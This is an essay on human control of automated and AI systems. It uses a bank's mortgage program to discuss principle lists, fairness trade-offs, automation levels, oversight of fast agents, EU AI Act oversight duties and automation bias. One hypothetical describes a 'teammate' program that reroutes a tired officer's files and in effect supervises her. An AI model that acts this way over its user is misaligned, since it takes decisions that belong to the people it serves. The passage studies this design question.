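If one design is at least as good as another on every principle and better on some, a list of principles is enough for the bank to choose it. Such cases become rarer as the list grows. If two designs have unrelated scores on each of the seven European requirements, with no ties, the chance that one of them wins on all seven is 2 × (1/2)⁷, or one in 64. For nine categories it is one in 256. Real scores are related, so the true figures will differ, but adding a principle can never make it more likely that one design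 wins on all of them. In all other cases the bank needs something that the list does not contain, such as weights, an order of priority or a minimum score for each principle.

Microsoft (2019) acknowledges on its printed cards for designers that the guidelines are not rules and that some cases call for trade-offs. The broader lists do contain a few priorities. Ozmen Garibay and colleagues put preventing harm "above all", and Xu wants accountability processes to put human well-being ahead of efficiency. Neither priority would have decided the overdose case, because untreated pain and overdose are both harms, and both affect human well-being.

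### Who is left out?

Microsoft's guidelines can fairly be criticised for focusing on users' interests and neglecting everyone else's. Only the guideline on social biases clearly protects other people, and it mainly concerns stereotypes in the system's language and behaviour. The team could reply that they set out to improve interfaces. The socio-technical tradition has a similar gap. Herrmann acknowledges that its methods focus on people inside the system, such as the officer, and underestimate fairness to those outside it, such as the applicant. He thinks outsiders will get enough attention only if insiders make fairness part of their own values and responsibilities, and he suggests adding a heuristic for this.

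The complaint is less fair to the broader lists. The European Commission's page says that AI should benefit all human beings, including future generations, and that developers should take other living beings into account. Ozmen Garibay and colleagues warn about tools that help people in general while marginalising subgroups. But mentioning someone's interests is easier than protecting them. An applicant can ask for redress, but a group may not know that it has anything to complain about, because each refusal can look reasonable by itself. The bank therefore has to compare refusal rates across groups. Future generations and wild animals cannot complain at all, so without a measurable limit, such as one on the electricity used per application, a designer could comply just by considering them.

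The lists also differ on why the environment matters. Xu's definition of sustainability supports environmental well-being in order to prioritise human well-being, while the European text mentions other living beings without citing a benefit to people. For example, if a data centre drained a wetland that nobody visits or depends on, the loss of its frogs would count under the European wording but might not under Xu's.

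### One word for different values

Both of those texts endorse sustainability, so a survey of principles would count them as agreeing. *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, a report from the University of Southampton, finds an emerging consensus across organisations and countries on seven principles, including transparency, fairness and human oversight, and takes this as a sign of a mature understanding of trustworthy AI. But organisations can use the same word to mean different things, and even "trustworthy" is unclear. In AlgorithmWatch's *‘Trustworthy AI’ is not an appropriate framework*, commentators on the European draft asked what the word added to "reliable" or "ethical", and whether it described the AI or the people behind it.

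Two fairness measures that Ozmen Garibay and colleagues list, demographic parity and equalised odds, can conflict mathematically. Demographic parity requires a bank to approve the same share of loan applicants from each group. Equalised odds requires the approval rate to be the same across groups among applicants who would repay, and also among those who would not.

Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for a loan, and 80 in group A and 50 in group B would repay. A program that predicts perfectly approves exactly those people. It satisfies equalised odds, but it fails demographic parity because it approves 80 per cent of A and 50 per cent of B. The bank could instead approve 65 from each group, but it would then have to refuse 15 people in A who would repay and lend to 15 in B who would not, which breaks equalised odds. No program can satisfy both measures here without making more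 mistakes. People who prefer equalised odds think that lending should follow the ability to repay, whatever caused the difference between the groups, while those who prefer parity may think that the bank should help to correct past discrimination, even if that means making some bad loans. Both sides favour fairness, and the European requirement does not specify which measure to use.

I think the objection is correct about this, but the shared vocabulary is still useful. Xu argues that common principles let engineers, ethicists and policymakers work together, and a bank that has committed to fairness can at least be asked which measure it uses. The bank can also start fixing some programs before the argument about parity is settled. For example, a program that approved all 80 reliable borrowers in group A but only 30 of the 50 in group B would break both rules.

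## Can a system be highly automated and still under human control?

All four lists of principles ask for human control, yet a bank buys a mortgage program mainly to automate work. For decades, most engineers assumed that more automation meant less human control. The assumption goes back at least to 1951, when the psychologist Paul Fitts and his colleagues studied air traffic control and listed what people and machines each do best. They thought people were better at noticing faint signals, recognising patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts and exercising judgement. Machines were better at reacting quickly, applying force smoothly, repeating routine tasks, calculating and doing many things at once. A designer could then assign each task in a job to whichever did it better. On this view, a person loses control of every task given to a machine. The person's share of the work also shrinks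 as machines improve, and machines already recognise many patterns better than people do.

### Ten levels and four stages

In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, turned the division of labour into a scale. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, reproduces its best-known version, which runs roughly as follows:

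1. The computer gives no help.
2. It lists all the options.
3. It narrows them down to a few.
4. It recommends one.
5. It carries out its recommendation if the person approves.
6. It allows the person a limited time to veto, then goes ahead.
7. It acts, and always reports afterwards.
8. It acts, and reports only if the person asks.
9. It acts, and reports only if its own program calls for a report.
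10. It handles everything and ignores the person.

A mortgage program that recommends a decision but leaves the loan officer to make it and carry it out is at level 4. One that sends out refusals overnight and gives her a list of them in the morning is at level 7.

A single level of automation describes such a program poorly, because the program does several kinds of work. In 2000 Sheridan and two psychologists, Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens, distinguished four stages, each of which can have its own level: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The mortgage program might collect payslips and calculate a score with almost no help, leave the decision to the officer, and then send the letter by itself.

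Shneiderman thinks the stages still implied that full automation is the goal. That seems unfair to Parasuraman and his colleagues, who asked which functions to automate and how far, and proposed judging the answer mainly by its effects on people's workload, awareness, complacency and skill. The criticism applies better to how others used the scale. Sheridan himself remarked that people had taken the levels more seriously than expected. The Society of Automotive Engineers later adopted six levels for self-driving cars, and each step up reduces the driver's role. The human-factors researchers Jamieson and Skraaning agree with a colleague that such models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems.

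### Shneiderman's two dimensions

Shneiderman instead plots automation on one axis and human control on the other, so a design can score high on both. The table shows where some of his examples fall, including four ways of giving pain relief to a hospital patient.

| | Low automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|
| **High human control** | Piano, bicycle; a pump that gives a dose when the patient squeezes a trigger | Camera, lift; a pump with a trigger, plus sensors that adjust the dose to the patient |
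| **Low human control** | Mousetrap, land mine; a drip that gives a fixed dose | Airbag, pacemaker; a pump that sets every dose by sensor |

Shneiderman usually wants designers to aim for both high automation and high human control. A camera fits this aim because it leaves the photographer in charge of the picture. In a lift, software coordinates several cars and keeps the doors shut between floors, but passengers choose the floor and firefighters can override the system. Some designs call for mainly one or the other. An airbag has to inflate before anyone could approve it, while automating a piano would defeat the purpose of learning to play.

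The pain pump shows both the appeal of the framework and a difficulty with it. A simple pump with a trigger needs an interlock, a safety device that typically blocks further doses for six to ten minutes. Shneiderman's preferred pump adds sensors, machine learning, an explanation of the limits and a control centre that monitors hundreds of pumps, while the patient keeps the trigger. But if the patient squeezes the trigger twice in five minutes, the pump must either deliver the second dose or block it. Giving the interlock more control over that decision still leaves the patient with less.

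A system can be both highly automated and under high human control because using it involves many decisions. People can keep the ones they care about, such as when to ask for pain relief or which floor to go to, and leave the rest to the machine. "High human control" therefore has to mean control over the decisions that matter, and somebody has to specify which those are. Shneiderman offers no measure of this and lists objective measures of control and autonomy as future research, so two designers could reasonably place the same product at different points on the two scales.

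Shneiderman also marks danger zones at the edges of the diagram. His main case of excessive automation is MCAS, software on the Boeing 737 MAX that pushed the nose down when the one sensor it relied on indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle. By his account, the designers believed the system could not fail, so the manual did not mention it and pilots were not trained to override it. Two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people.

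"Excessive automation" is an odd name for the MCAS failure, because MCAS did one small job, much less than the autopilot that airline pilots use every day. The pilots lacked knowledge of the system and a practised way to stop it. Boeing kept MCAS in the redesigned aircraft, but made it compare two sensors, act only once per event and never push the nose down harder than a pilot could pull it up. The aircraft remained about as automated as before, and its pilots had more control. The redesign is good evidence for treating automation and human control as separate axes, though it also suggests that the fault was too little control rather than too much automation.

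Excessive human control lets people make deadly mistakes that a machine could prevent. Shneiderman's remedies include ignition locks that test a driver's breath for alcohol, systems that stop trains from taking bends too fast, and a lock that prevents pilots from engaging reverse thrust until the aircraft is on the ground. These remove options that hardly anyone would want in the circumstances.

### The unprepared supervisor

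In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a problem that affects even well-placed designs. She argued that automating industrial processes may expand the problems with human operators instead of eliminating them. Designers who regard operators as unreliable automate whatever they can. The operator is left with the remaining tasks, as Licklider had noticed in 1960, and also has to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

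As an automated system becomes more reliable, its operator becomes less prepared to take over. Suppose a control system in a chemical plant fails once a month, so its operator gets fairly good at taking over. Engineers then improve the system until it fails once in ten years. The plant is much safer on most days, but the operator may face a first real failure after years of monitoring, with skills that have faded. Human Factors 101's *The Ironies of Automation* (2020) adds that people need time to switch from monitoring to controlling.

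Shneiderman cites Bainbridge as a critic of autonomy, but her argument also counts against the combination he favours, high automation with high human control, wherever "human control" means that someone stands by to rescue the system. He concedes that fading skills and the difficulty of staying vigilant remain hard problems. The lift and the camera largely avoid them, because a lift's brakes hold it without anyone's help if the cable breaks, and a photographer can retake a blurred picture. The 737 MAX crews, however, had to diagnose the fault and take over within minutes. Automation and human control are easiest to combine when a failure is harmless or reversible, and hardest when a person has to step in quickly.

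### Tool or teammate?

Shneiderman insists that computers are not teammates, collaborators or partners. He thinks designers who stop seeing them that way will make better use of capabilities people lack, such as advanced sensors and powerful algorithms, and will be clearer about human responsibility. In 2024, Xu and Gao instead proposed treating a person and an AI system as two cognitive agents in one "joint cognitive system". Each perceives the situation, interprets it and predicts what will happen next, and the AI also monitors its user's state. People lead and keep ultimate authority. Xu calls critics' worries about losing oversight valid and regards human leadership as the answer.

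Both camps give people the final say, but in practice they disagree about what to build when a machine can detect something its user has missed. Suppose the loan officer approves 30 applications in a row, each in under ten seconds. A program designed as a teammate might infer that she is tired and pass the remaining files to a colleague. One designed as a tool might display her approval times and let her set a minimum time in advance. The teammate could catch a lapse she would never notice, but she could not easily predict when it would intervene, and it would in effect be supervising the person meant to supervise it. The tool is predictable but depends on her to act.

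Shneiderman has some evidence that names affect how people use a system. He argues that Tesla's name "Autopilot" suggests more capability than the system has and can encourage drivers to pay less attention. "Teammate" could likewise suggest that a program shares the blame for a bad loan, although the bank cannot discipline it and the applicant cannot sue it. Xu's description fits today's agents better than "tool" does, since they can send emails without being asked, but Shneiderman's point about responsibility holds under either name. Neither Xu nor Shneiderman explains how a loan officer could use her ultimate authority over software that works faster than she can read.

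### Agents that outpace their reviewers

That problem is now a practical one. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a report of 20 November for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. They also found that time horizons on METR's mostly software-related tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. A time horizon measures difficulty as the time skilled people need for tasks that an agent has a 50 per cent chance of completing. Researchers estimate it by timing people on a set of tasks and fitting a curve that relates those times to the agent's chance of success, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. It does not measure how long an agent can run alone, and agents usually finish several times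 faster than people when they succeed.

The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than their exact length in hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's method and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent under every variation, but that a systematic error in the human timings could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. Everyday work is also messier than test tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents complete 46 per cent of its two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own, double the share in March. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that an 80 per cent success rate holds only for tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google.

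Agents are awkward to supervise because they can do long pieces of work alone but fail often enough that someone has to check the results. One person may also have to supervise several at once. According to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), more than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four agents at once by mid-October, and over a tenth were running at least 16.

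Imagine that the bank lets a group of agents prepare mortgage files, and together they take 600 actions an hour. The officer needs 30 seconds to check one action, so she can check 120 an hour, or one in five. If one action in a hundred is wrong, the agents make six mistakes an hour, and random checks will cover about one of them. To check everything, the bank would need five officers, or ten if the agents doubled their speed. Even then, each officer would spend the hour looking at work that was 99 per cent correct, which creates a risk of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

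The officer can still control what matters if the bank stops treating every action alike. She can set the goals by deciding which files the agents work on and what a complete file contains. People still seem to have an advantage in this kind of judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff considered none of the tests useful.

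The bank can also limit the agents' permissions, so that they can read payslips and edit drafts but cannot reach the payment system. Like an interlock, this limit holds even when nobody is watching, so it does not depend on the alert supervisor whom Bainbridge thought designers could not count on. Shneiderman observes that lifts can run under greater computer control because their shafts are standardised, and permissions similarly restrict what an agent can do.

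The system can then require approval only for steps that nobody can undo. Suppose that 585 of the 600 actions are searches and edits to drafts, and 15 send something out of the bank, such as a refusal letter. The officer can spend half an hour checking those 15, at two minutes each, and the other half hour spot-checking 60 of the rest. She now checks 75 actions instead of 120, but they include all 15 irreversible ones, whereas 120 random checks would have included only about three.

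Everything else depends on being able to undo actions, which is why Shneiderman wants them to be rapid, incremental and reversible. He notes that after stock-market flash crashes, market managers can often repair the damage if they have adequate logs of the trades. The bank would need similar logs, and copies of its files that the agents could not alter. Some mistakes can be reversed only for a limited time. The officer can easily correct a wrong income figure in a draft, but not after the bank has based a refusal on it and the applicant has lost the house. Somebody also has to decide which actions are reversible, and if the agents do this, a letter they wrongly classify as reversible will go out unchecked.

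### A company that doubled its output

Programmers have gone further than most in working this way, because they can usually undo a change to their code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports on 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer told them in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. Output was measured in pull requests, proposed changes that colleagues normally review before they become part of the product. The average rose from 21 a month per active developer in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026, by which time the company labelled about 90 per cent of pull requests as AI-authored. In their strictest comparison, which removes company-wide trends, He and colleagues attribute an increase of about 1.5 times to AI use.

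The share of changes that developers later undid did not rise. Nor had the changes become trivial, since the median size grew from 35 lines to 61. This is fairly strong evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. It also shows that a company can have machines write most of its code without having to undo a larger share of the changes.

A low revert rate is weak evidence that people were in control, because developers revert a change only after somebody notices a fault. The number of pull requests roughly tripled while the pool of reviewers grew by half. The share that any person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share that drew a written comment from a person fell from about 39 to 21 per cent, while automated review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. The low revert rate could mean that the code was good, that the automated reviewers were good, or that some faults had not yet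 surfaced. He and colleagues acknowledge that reverts miss defects, incidents and code that will be hard to maintain. Developers may also leave a working change in place even if nobody would have chosen to make it.

Reviewers still scrutinised AI-authored changes. When He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, the AI-authored ones were no less likely to get a human review. They drew about 9 per cent more comments and took about 20 per cent longer to get from the first human review to acceptance. Attention per change fell mainly because the number of changes grew so much.

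The company was an unusually favourable case, with no limit on its spending on AI tools, but human review has also declined elsewhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations and reports that by June 2026 human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36 per cent of their early-2024 level for changes made with AI, and to 46 per cent for other changes. In the survey behind *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a quarter of developers used AI to decide which changes needed most of their attention during review. That may be sensible, but it makes reviewers less likely to see a fault that the AI fails to flag.

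He and colleagues recommend that companies decide in advance which changes may go through without human review, and keep track of the code that people no longer read. The company they studied began approving some changes automatically towards the end. Its managers kept the same kind of control as the officer who checks only the letters if they chose those changes because a fault would do little harm and engineers could easily remove it, but not if they let through whatever the reviewers had no time to read.

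## What must a person be able to do to be in control?

A reviewer who approves a change to a program without having time to read it takes part in the decision but doesn't control it. Similarly, a soldier who presses a button whenever a light comes on is "in the loop", but a simple switch could do his job. Diplomats and campaigners faced this problem in the 2010s when they debated autonomous weapons. Many states agreed that people should keep control over lethal force, and the phrase "meaningful human control" became popular, but neither lawmakers nor designers had a detailed account of what it meant.

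### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, looked for an answer in the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of when people are responsible for their ordinary actions. It holds that a person is responsible for an action if the process that led to it would have responded to strong reasons for acting differently, and if that process is her own. Someone whose agoraphobia stops her from going out to help a person in the street fails the first condition, because she recognises the reason to go but cannot act on it. Someone who has been brainwashed fails the second. A person who settles an important matter by tossing a coin is still responsible for the decision, because she chose to rely on the coin.

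Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the theory to actions that people carry out through machines, and propose two conditions. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances and to the facts that bear on them. The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand what it can do and that others may rightly hold her to account for what it does.

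They explain tracking with a pair of "what if" statements adapted from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Suppose a program has to recognise wolves in photographs. It tracks wolves if both of these hold across a wide range of situations:

- if the picture showed a wolf, the program would label it "wolf";
- if the picture did not show a wolf, the program would not label it "wolf".

In a well-known example, a program learned to separate wolves from huskies and seemed to do it very well. But most of the wolf pictures had snow in the background, and the program relied on the snow. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. A good record on existing pictures therefore does not establish tracking. To test for it, somebody has to change the relevant fact while leaving the rest alone, then change other facts while leaving the relevant one alone. For the bank's mortgage program, this would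 mean raising an applicant's income to see whether the score improves, then changing only her postcode to see whether the score stays the same. The program need not be perfect, but someone has to decide how reliable it must be.

The definition does not specify whose reasons count. An automated car should obey traffic law even if its owner would prefer to speed, so the legislators' reasons take precedence over the owner's. Two people can agree on the definition and still disagree about whether a system meets it, because they disagree about which reasons are relevant. Surprisingly, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also accept that a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war can be under meaningful human control. If a commander knowingly uses it for military advantage, the weapon responds to his reasons and the attack is traceable to him. This is a very broad reading of "relevant moral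 reasons", but it keeps control separate from goodness. Similarly, a discriminatory lending program would be under control if it faithfully carried out a manager's wish to avoid certain neighbourhoods.

Under tracing, someone who was not there at the critical moment can still be responsible. A drunk driver may be unable to drive safely when she crashes, but she is responsible because she chose to drink when she knew she would drive. Similarly, a pilot should check before take-off that the aircraft's systems will let him do what he ought to do in an emergency. If he cannot reasonably check something, responsibility may lie with the engineers or inspectors he relied on.

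The same person must have both kinds of understanding. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its limits but assume that the commanders will answer for its use, while the commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Nobody satisfies the tracing condition, even though everybody means well. The same could easily happen at the bank. An engineer at the software company knows that the program learned from very few self-employed borrowers, while the loan officer knows that she will have to answer to the applicant. Unless one of them learns what the other knows, nobody meaningfully controls how the bank treats self-employed applicants.

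Being close to the action is therefore neither enough for control nor necessary for it. A commander could in principle control a weapon that selects its own targets by sending it only where it will behave as he intends. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubt that commanders can do this at present. They cite Dan Saxon, a former war-crimes prosecutor, who listed what a general would have to assess first, including the weapon's accuracy, its ability to comply with the law on that particular battlefield, the staff's ability to switch it off at once, and the enemy's ability to tamper with its software. Changing the surroundings instead of the machine can sometimes make control easier. A car that cannot deal safely with cyclists may still be under control if it has a lane separate from theirs.

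### Four properties for engineers

An engineer cannot directly make a system "responsive to moral reasons", so Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) translated the two conditions into four properties in *Meaningful human control*. The 13 researchers, who include van den Hoven, developed the properties by brainstorming across engineering, philosophy and design. The properties are therefore a reasoned proposal rather than an experimental result.

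One of their two cases is a hiring system. Applicants record answers to set questions on video, and an algorithm scores their facial expressions, choice of words and tone of voice for traits such as creativity and conscientiousness. The algorithm was trained on interviews with current employees and those employees' performance reviews. The employer sets a pass mark, and the software lists everyone above it. Applicants never see their scores, and neither they nor the employer gets an explanation.

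The first property is an explicit "moral operational design domain" that the system stays inside. Car makers already define an operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather and traffic in which a car can drive itself. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues add the situations in which a system ought to operate. A hammer can injure someone, for example, but people ought not to use it for that. In hiring, the employer may want to attract more applicants and reduce discrimination, while the applicants want some control over how they present themselves. The employer would have to write down how far each of these reasons limits the software. It might let the software score what applicants say but not their faces, or it might decide not to use the software at all, which the researchers explicitly allow.

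Second, the people and the AI need compatible representations of the task and of each other's limits. In the hiring case, the main problem is the meaning of competence. An employer may take a high score for "creativity" to mean that an applicant has original ideas, but the algorithm has learned only which expressions and phrases go with good performance reviews. If managers at the company tend to give good reviews to confident talkers, a shy and inventive applicant may score badly. Because the score is labelled "creativity", the employer would have no reason to suspect that it measured something else.

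The third property concerns the balance between what people can do and what others expect of them. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues adopt a rule from earlier work on human-machine systems, which amounts to

ability ≥ authority ≥ responsibility.

A person should not have authority over a task she cannot perform, or responsibility for a task over which she has no authority. A hiring manager may have full authority to reject the software's list, but if she merely signs it and has no way to judge the applicants herself, her authority exceeds her ability. The employer could satisfy the rule on paper by declaring her responsible for nothing, but tracing rules this out because it requires somebody to understand the system and answer for it. The employer would have to give her the interviews and enough time to watch some of them, or pass the responsibility up to whoever bought the software.

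The fourth property is an explicit link, in both directions, between what the AI does and the human decisions behind it. The person who chooses the pass mark should realise, when she chooses it, that she is deciding who gets an interview. It should also be possible to trace a rejection back to identifiable decisions, such as the pass mark and the choice of current employees as the model of a good worker. The employer needs records of these decisions and of who made them. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues admit that this property is stricter than the original tracing condition, but without records nobody could check whether that condition is met.

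They consider all four properties necessary but not sufficient, even together. Each is a matter of degree, and they do not say how much of each is needed, so an engineer still has no threshold to test against.

### What Article 14 requires

The EU's lawmakers took a different route to the same problem and started from the person who watches the system while it runs. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the official text of the AI Act's rule on human oversight, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Assessing people's creditworthiness is one of the high-risk uses, so the rule will cover the mortgage program. The company that supplies the program must enable the bank's overseer to do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

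- (a) Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies and malfunctions. The loan officer would need to know about the shortage of self-employed borrowers in the data, and would need some way of noticing if refusals suddenly doubled.
- (b) Remain aware of the risk of automation bias, particularly when the system recommends decisions, as the mortgage program does.
- (c) Interpret the output correctly. She has to know whether a score of 70 means a 70 per cent chance of repayment or a better score than 70 per cent of applicants.
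- (d) Decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output. Reversing a refusal would mean reopening the application, and not just correcting a figure on her screen.
- (e) Intervene, or halt the system in a safe state with a "stop" button or something similar. A program that stopped halfway through the night's letters might leave some applicants with no answer, so a safe state could be one in which every unsent letter waits for a person.

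A stricter rule covers systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. Two competent people must each verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. In policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a wrong match can lead to someone's detention, the EU or a member state can waive this requirement by law if it considers the check disproportionate.

Before selling the system, the provider must build in oversight measures where technically feasible, specify measures for the customer to carry out, or do both. The customer, which the Act calls the deployer, has its own duties under the European Commission's *Article 26*. The bank must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also follow the instructions, monitor the system, tell applicants that it is using the system, and generally keep the logs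 for at least six months. If the bank has reason to think that the system poses a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. Banks can meet the monitoring duty by complying with the governance rules already in financial law.

The two articles cover much of what the philosophers asked for, but neither sets a minimum time for each decision. A generous reading of the word "support" could include one.

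As of December 2026, these duties do not yet bind the bank or anyone else. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an EU amendment, part of the "digital omnibus", entered into force six days earlier and delayed them. National Law Review reports that the date for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for credit and employment, moved to 2 December 2027. For AI inside regulated products such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* confirms that the delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which contain both articles.

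The delay gives Europe's standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, time to finish the technical standards. Once the EU cites a standard in its Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the law (Data Protection Report, *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now*, 2026). The standard on human oversight is still a draft. Germany's standards institute, DIN, published its version, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), on 7 August and took public comments until 7 October. CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided to let AI Act standards skip the usual final vote if the consultation goes well. If they do this with the oversight standard, they will not deal with the comments until the next version. In the meantime, companies can consult *Human oversight guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency.

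The DIN draft may fill the gap about time. Its contents list has headings for the "reaction timeframe", for overload, and for cases in which real-time human intervention is technically infeasible. It also lists "Testing for automation bias", which goes further than asking the overseer to remain aware of that bias.

### How overseers behave

Awareness alone is weak protection. In an experiment at Volvo Cars, almost 30 per cent of people let a semi-autonomous car drive straight into an object on the road, according to *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, a Financial Times column in The Straits Times. The rate could be very different with another car or other drivers, but few oversight tasks are simpler. In a simulated emergency also described in the column, students followed a robot away from the fire exits.

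Automation bias can cause two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert. In a commission error, a person follows the machine's wrong advice despite other evidence against it. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) describes commission errors among police in London, who checked possible matches from a live facial recognition system and judged them to be correct at three times the true rate.

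Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, collected 41 laws, guidelines and other official documents that call for people to oversee government algorithms. Of these, 20 restrict decisions made "solely" by machine, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". He compared what these documents expect of people with research on how people behave. An agency can escape the first kind of rule by having someone rubber-stamp the output. According to most of the studies Green reviews, people are not good at deciding when to overrule a machine, which the other two kinds of rule depend on.

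His evidence bears on the items in Article 14. Studies have found that explanations, which are meant to help overseers interpret output, can make people trust a recommendation more even when it is wrong. Showing people how a model works has made them worse at detecting its errors. Automation bias persists after training and after explicit instructions to verify. People do override recommendations, but often badly. American judges with access to risk scores frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, and they often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

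A little arithmetic explains why overriding is so hard to do well. Suppose the mortgage program decides 1,000 applications and gets 100 wrong. The officer catches half of those mistakes, but also reverses one in 20 of the correct decisions. She repairs 50 decisions and spoils 45, so all her work improves the total by five. Now suppose the software company halves the number of mistakes and her judgement stays the same. She repairs 25 and spoils about 48, and the bank would make fewer mistakes without her. In general, if the program is wrong in a share *e* of cases, and she reverses a share *h* of its wrong decisions and a share *f* of its right ones, she improves accuracy only if

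*h*/*f* > (1 − *e*)/*e*.

If the program's error rate is 10 per cent, her overrides reduce the total number of mistakes only if she is more than nine times as likely to reverse a wrong decision as a right one. At 5 per cent, she must be more than 19 times as likely, so she has to be more discerning as the program becomes more accurate. But if a wrongful refusal does much more harm than a bad loan, overrides that prevent refusals can be worthwhile even if they increase the total.

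Another of Green's findings poses a problem for the tracking condition, which requires the system to respond to human reasons. In experiments, people who saw a risk score gave more weight to risk, relative to other considerations, when they made simulated bail and sentencing decisions, and they did so without realising it. Their reasons had shifted towards what the system measured. A designer who checked afterwards might find that the judge and the program agreed, without seeing that the score had changed the judge's reasons.

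The evidence is mixed. Staff who used a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of its errors. People also do better with some algorithms if they have to make a preliminary decision before seeing the algorithm's suggestion, but this takes time, and organisations often buy these systems to save time. Green regards how good oversight can get as an open question, but doubts that training and design can fix the problem completely, because checking a prediction from an inscrutable system can be harder than making one.

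### When oversight excuses the system

Green's second argument is that a rule requiring oversight can do harm even if the overseer does none, because it reassures people that a flawed system is safe to use. In *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis* (2016), the state's supreme court considered COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. Although the court had heard about possible errors and bias, it allowed judges to use the scores in sentencing as long as they exercised their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this contradictory, because the scores are useful only if they sometimes change sentences, and a judge's discretion cannot guarantee that they are good enough to do so.

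Green's argument applies only partly to the EU's law, because Article 14 is one of several requirements for high-risk systems and is aimed particularly at risks that remain after the provider has met the others. A provider therefore cannot offer an overseer in place of an accurate program. But the argument applies fully to the bank's managers, who may still find it easier to add another reviewer than to ask whether they should be using the program.

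Green would make public agencies answer that question first. Before adopting an algorithm for high-stakes decisions, an agency would have to justify it in writing, with evidence that people can oversee it in the way proposed. The public would then have to review and approve the plan. Green calls this institutional oversight. It fits the tracing condition fairly well, since it puts the duty to understand the system on the people who choose it. It would also be slow, and an agency that could not produce the evidence might have to keep using a worse process without the algorithm. Green's case is strongest where the algorithm is poor. In Detroit, police arrested a Black man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time, blamed a sloppy investigation, and the detective faced discipline.

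### The moral crumple zone

The detective is in what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone" (*Moral Crumple Zones*, 2019). Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure over which she had limited control, which protects the reputation of the technology and the people behind it.

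Elish's most detailed example is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania at 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979. Workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the water that carried heat away from the reactor's cooling circuit. The reactor shut itself down, as designed. A relief valve then opened to release pressure and jammed, so cooling water drained away. Backup pipes could not help because somebody had left their valves closed after a test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed this. The operators, facing many alarms at once, had to infer the amount of water from a different tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and switched off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the core melted.

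Within two weeks, a front-page headline in the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident primarily on human error. The operators did make it worse, as Elish acknowledges, but they acted on wrong information from a control room that other people had designed. The plant's managers had also known about the clogging for weeks and kept the reactor running. Under the engineers' rule, the operators had authority over the pumps and took responsibility for the result, but lacked the ability to know what was happening in the core.

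Elish also cites the safety driver of the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Her job was to watch the system and take over in an emergency, much as Volvo's drivers were supposed to do, and she faced a possible manslaughter charge. Whether she was at fault depends on what she was doing at the time, but the company had given her a job that people are known to do badly. Oversight rules can create similar jobs. Once the bank has named the loan officer as the person who can override the program, she can be blamed for a wrongful refusal. Article 26 protects her by requiring that she have competence, training, authority and support, so an investigator should ask whether she had them before asking what she did.

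### Five things an overseer needs

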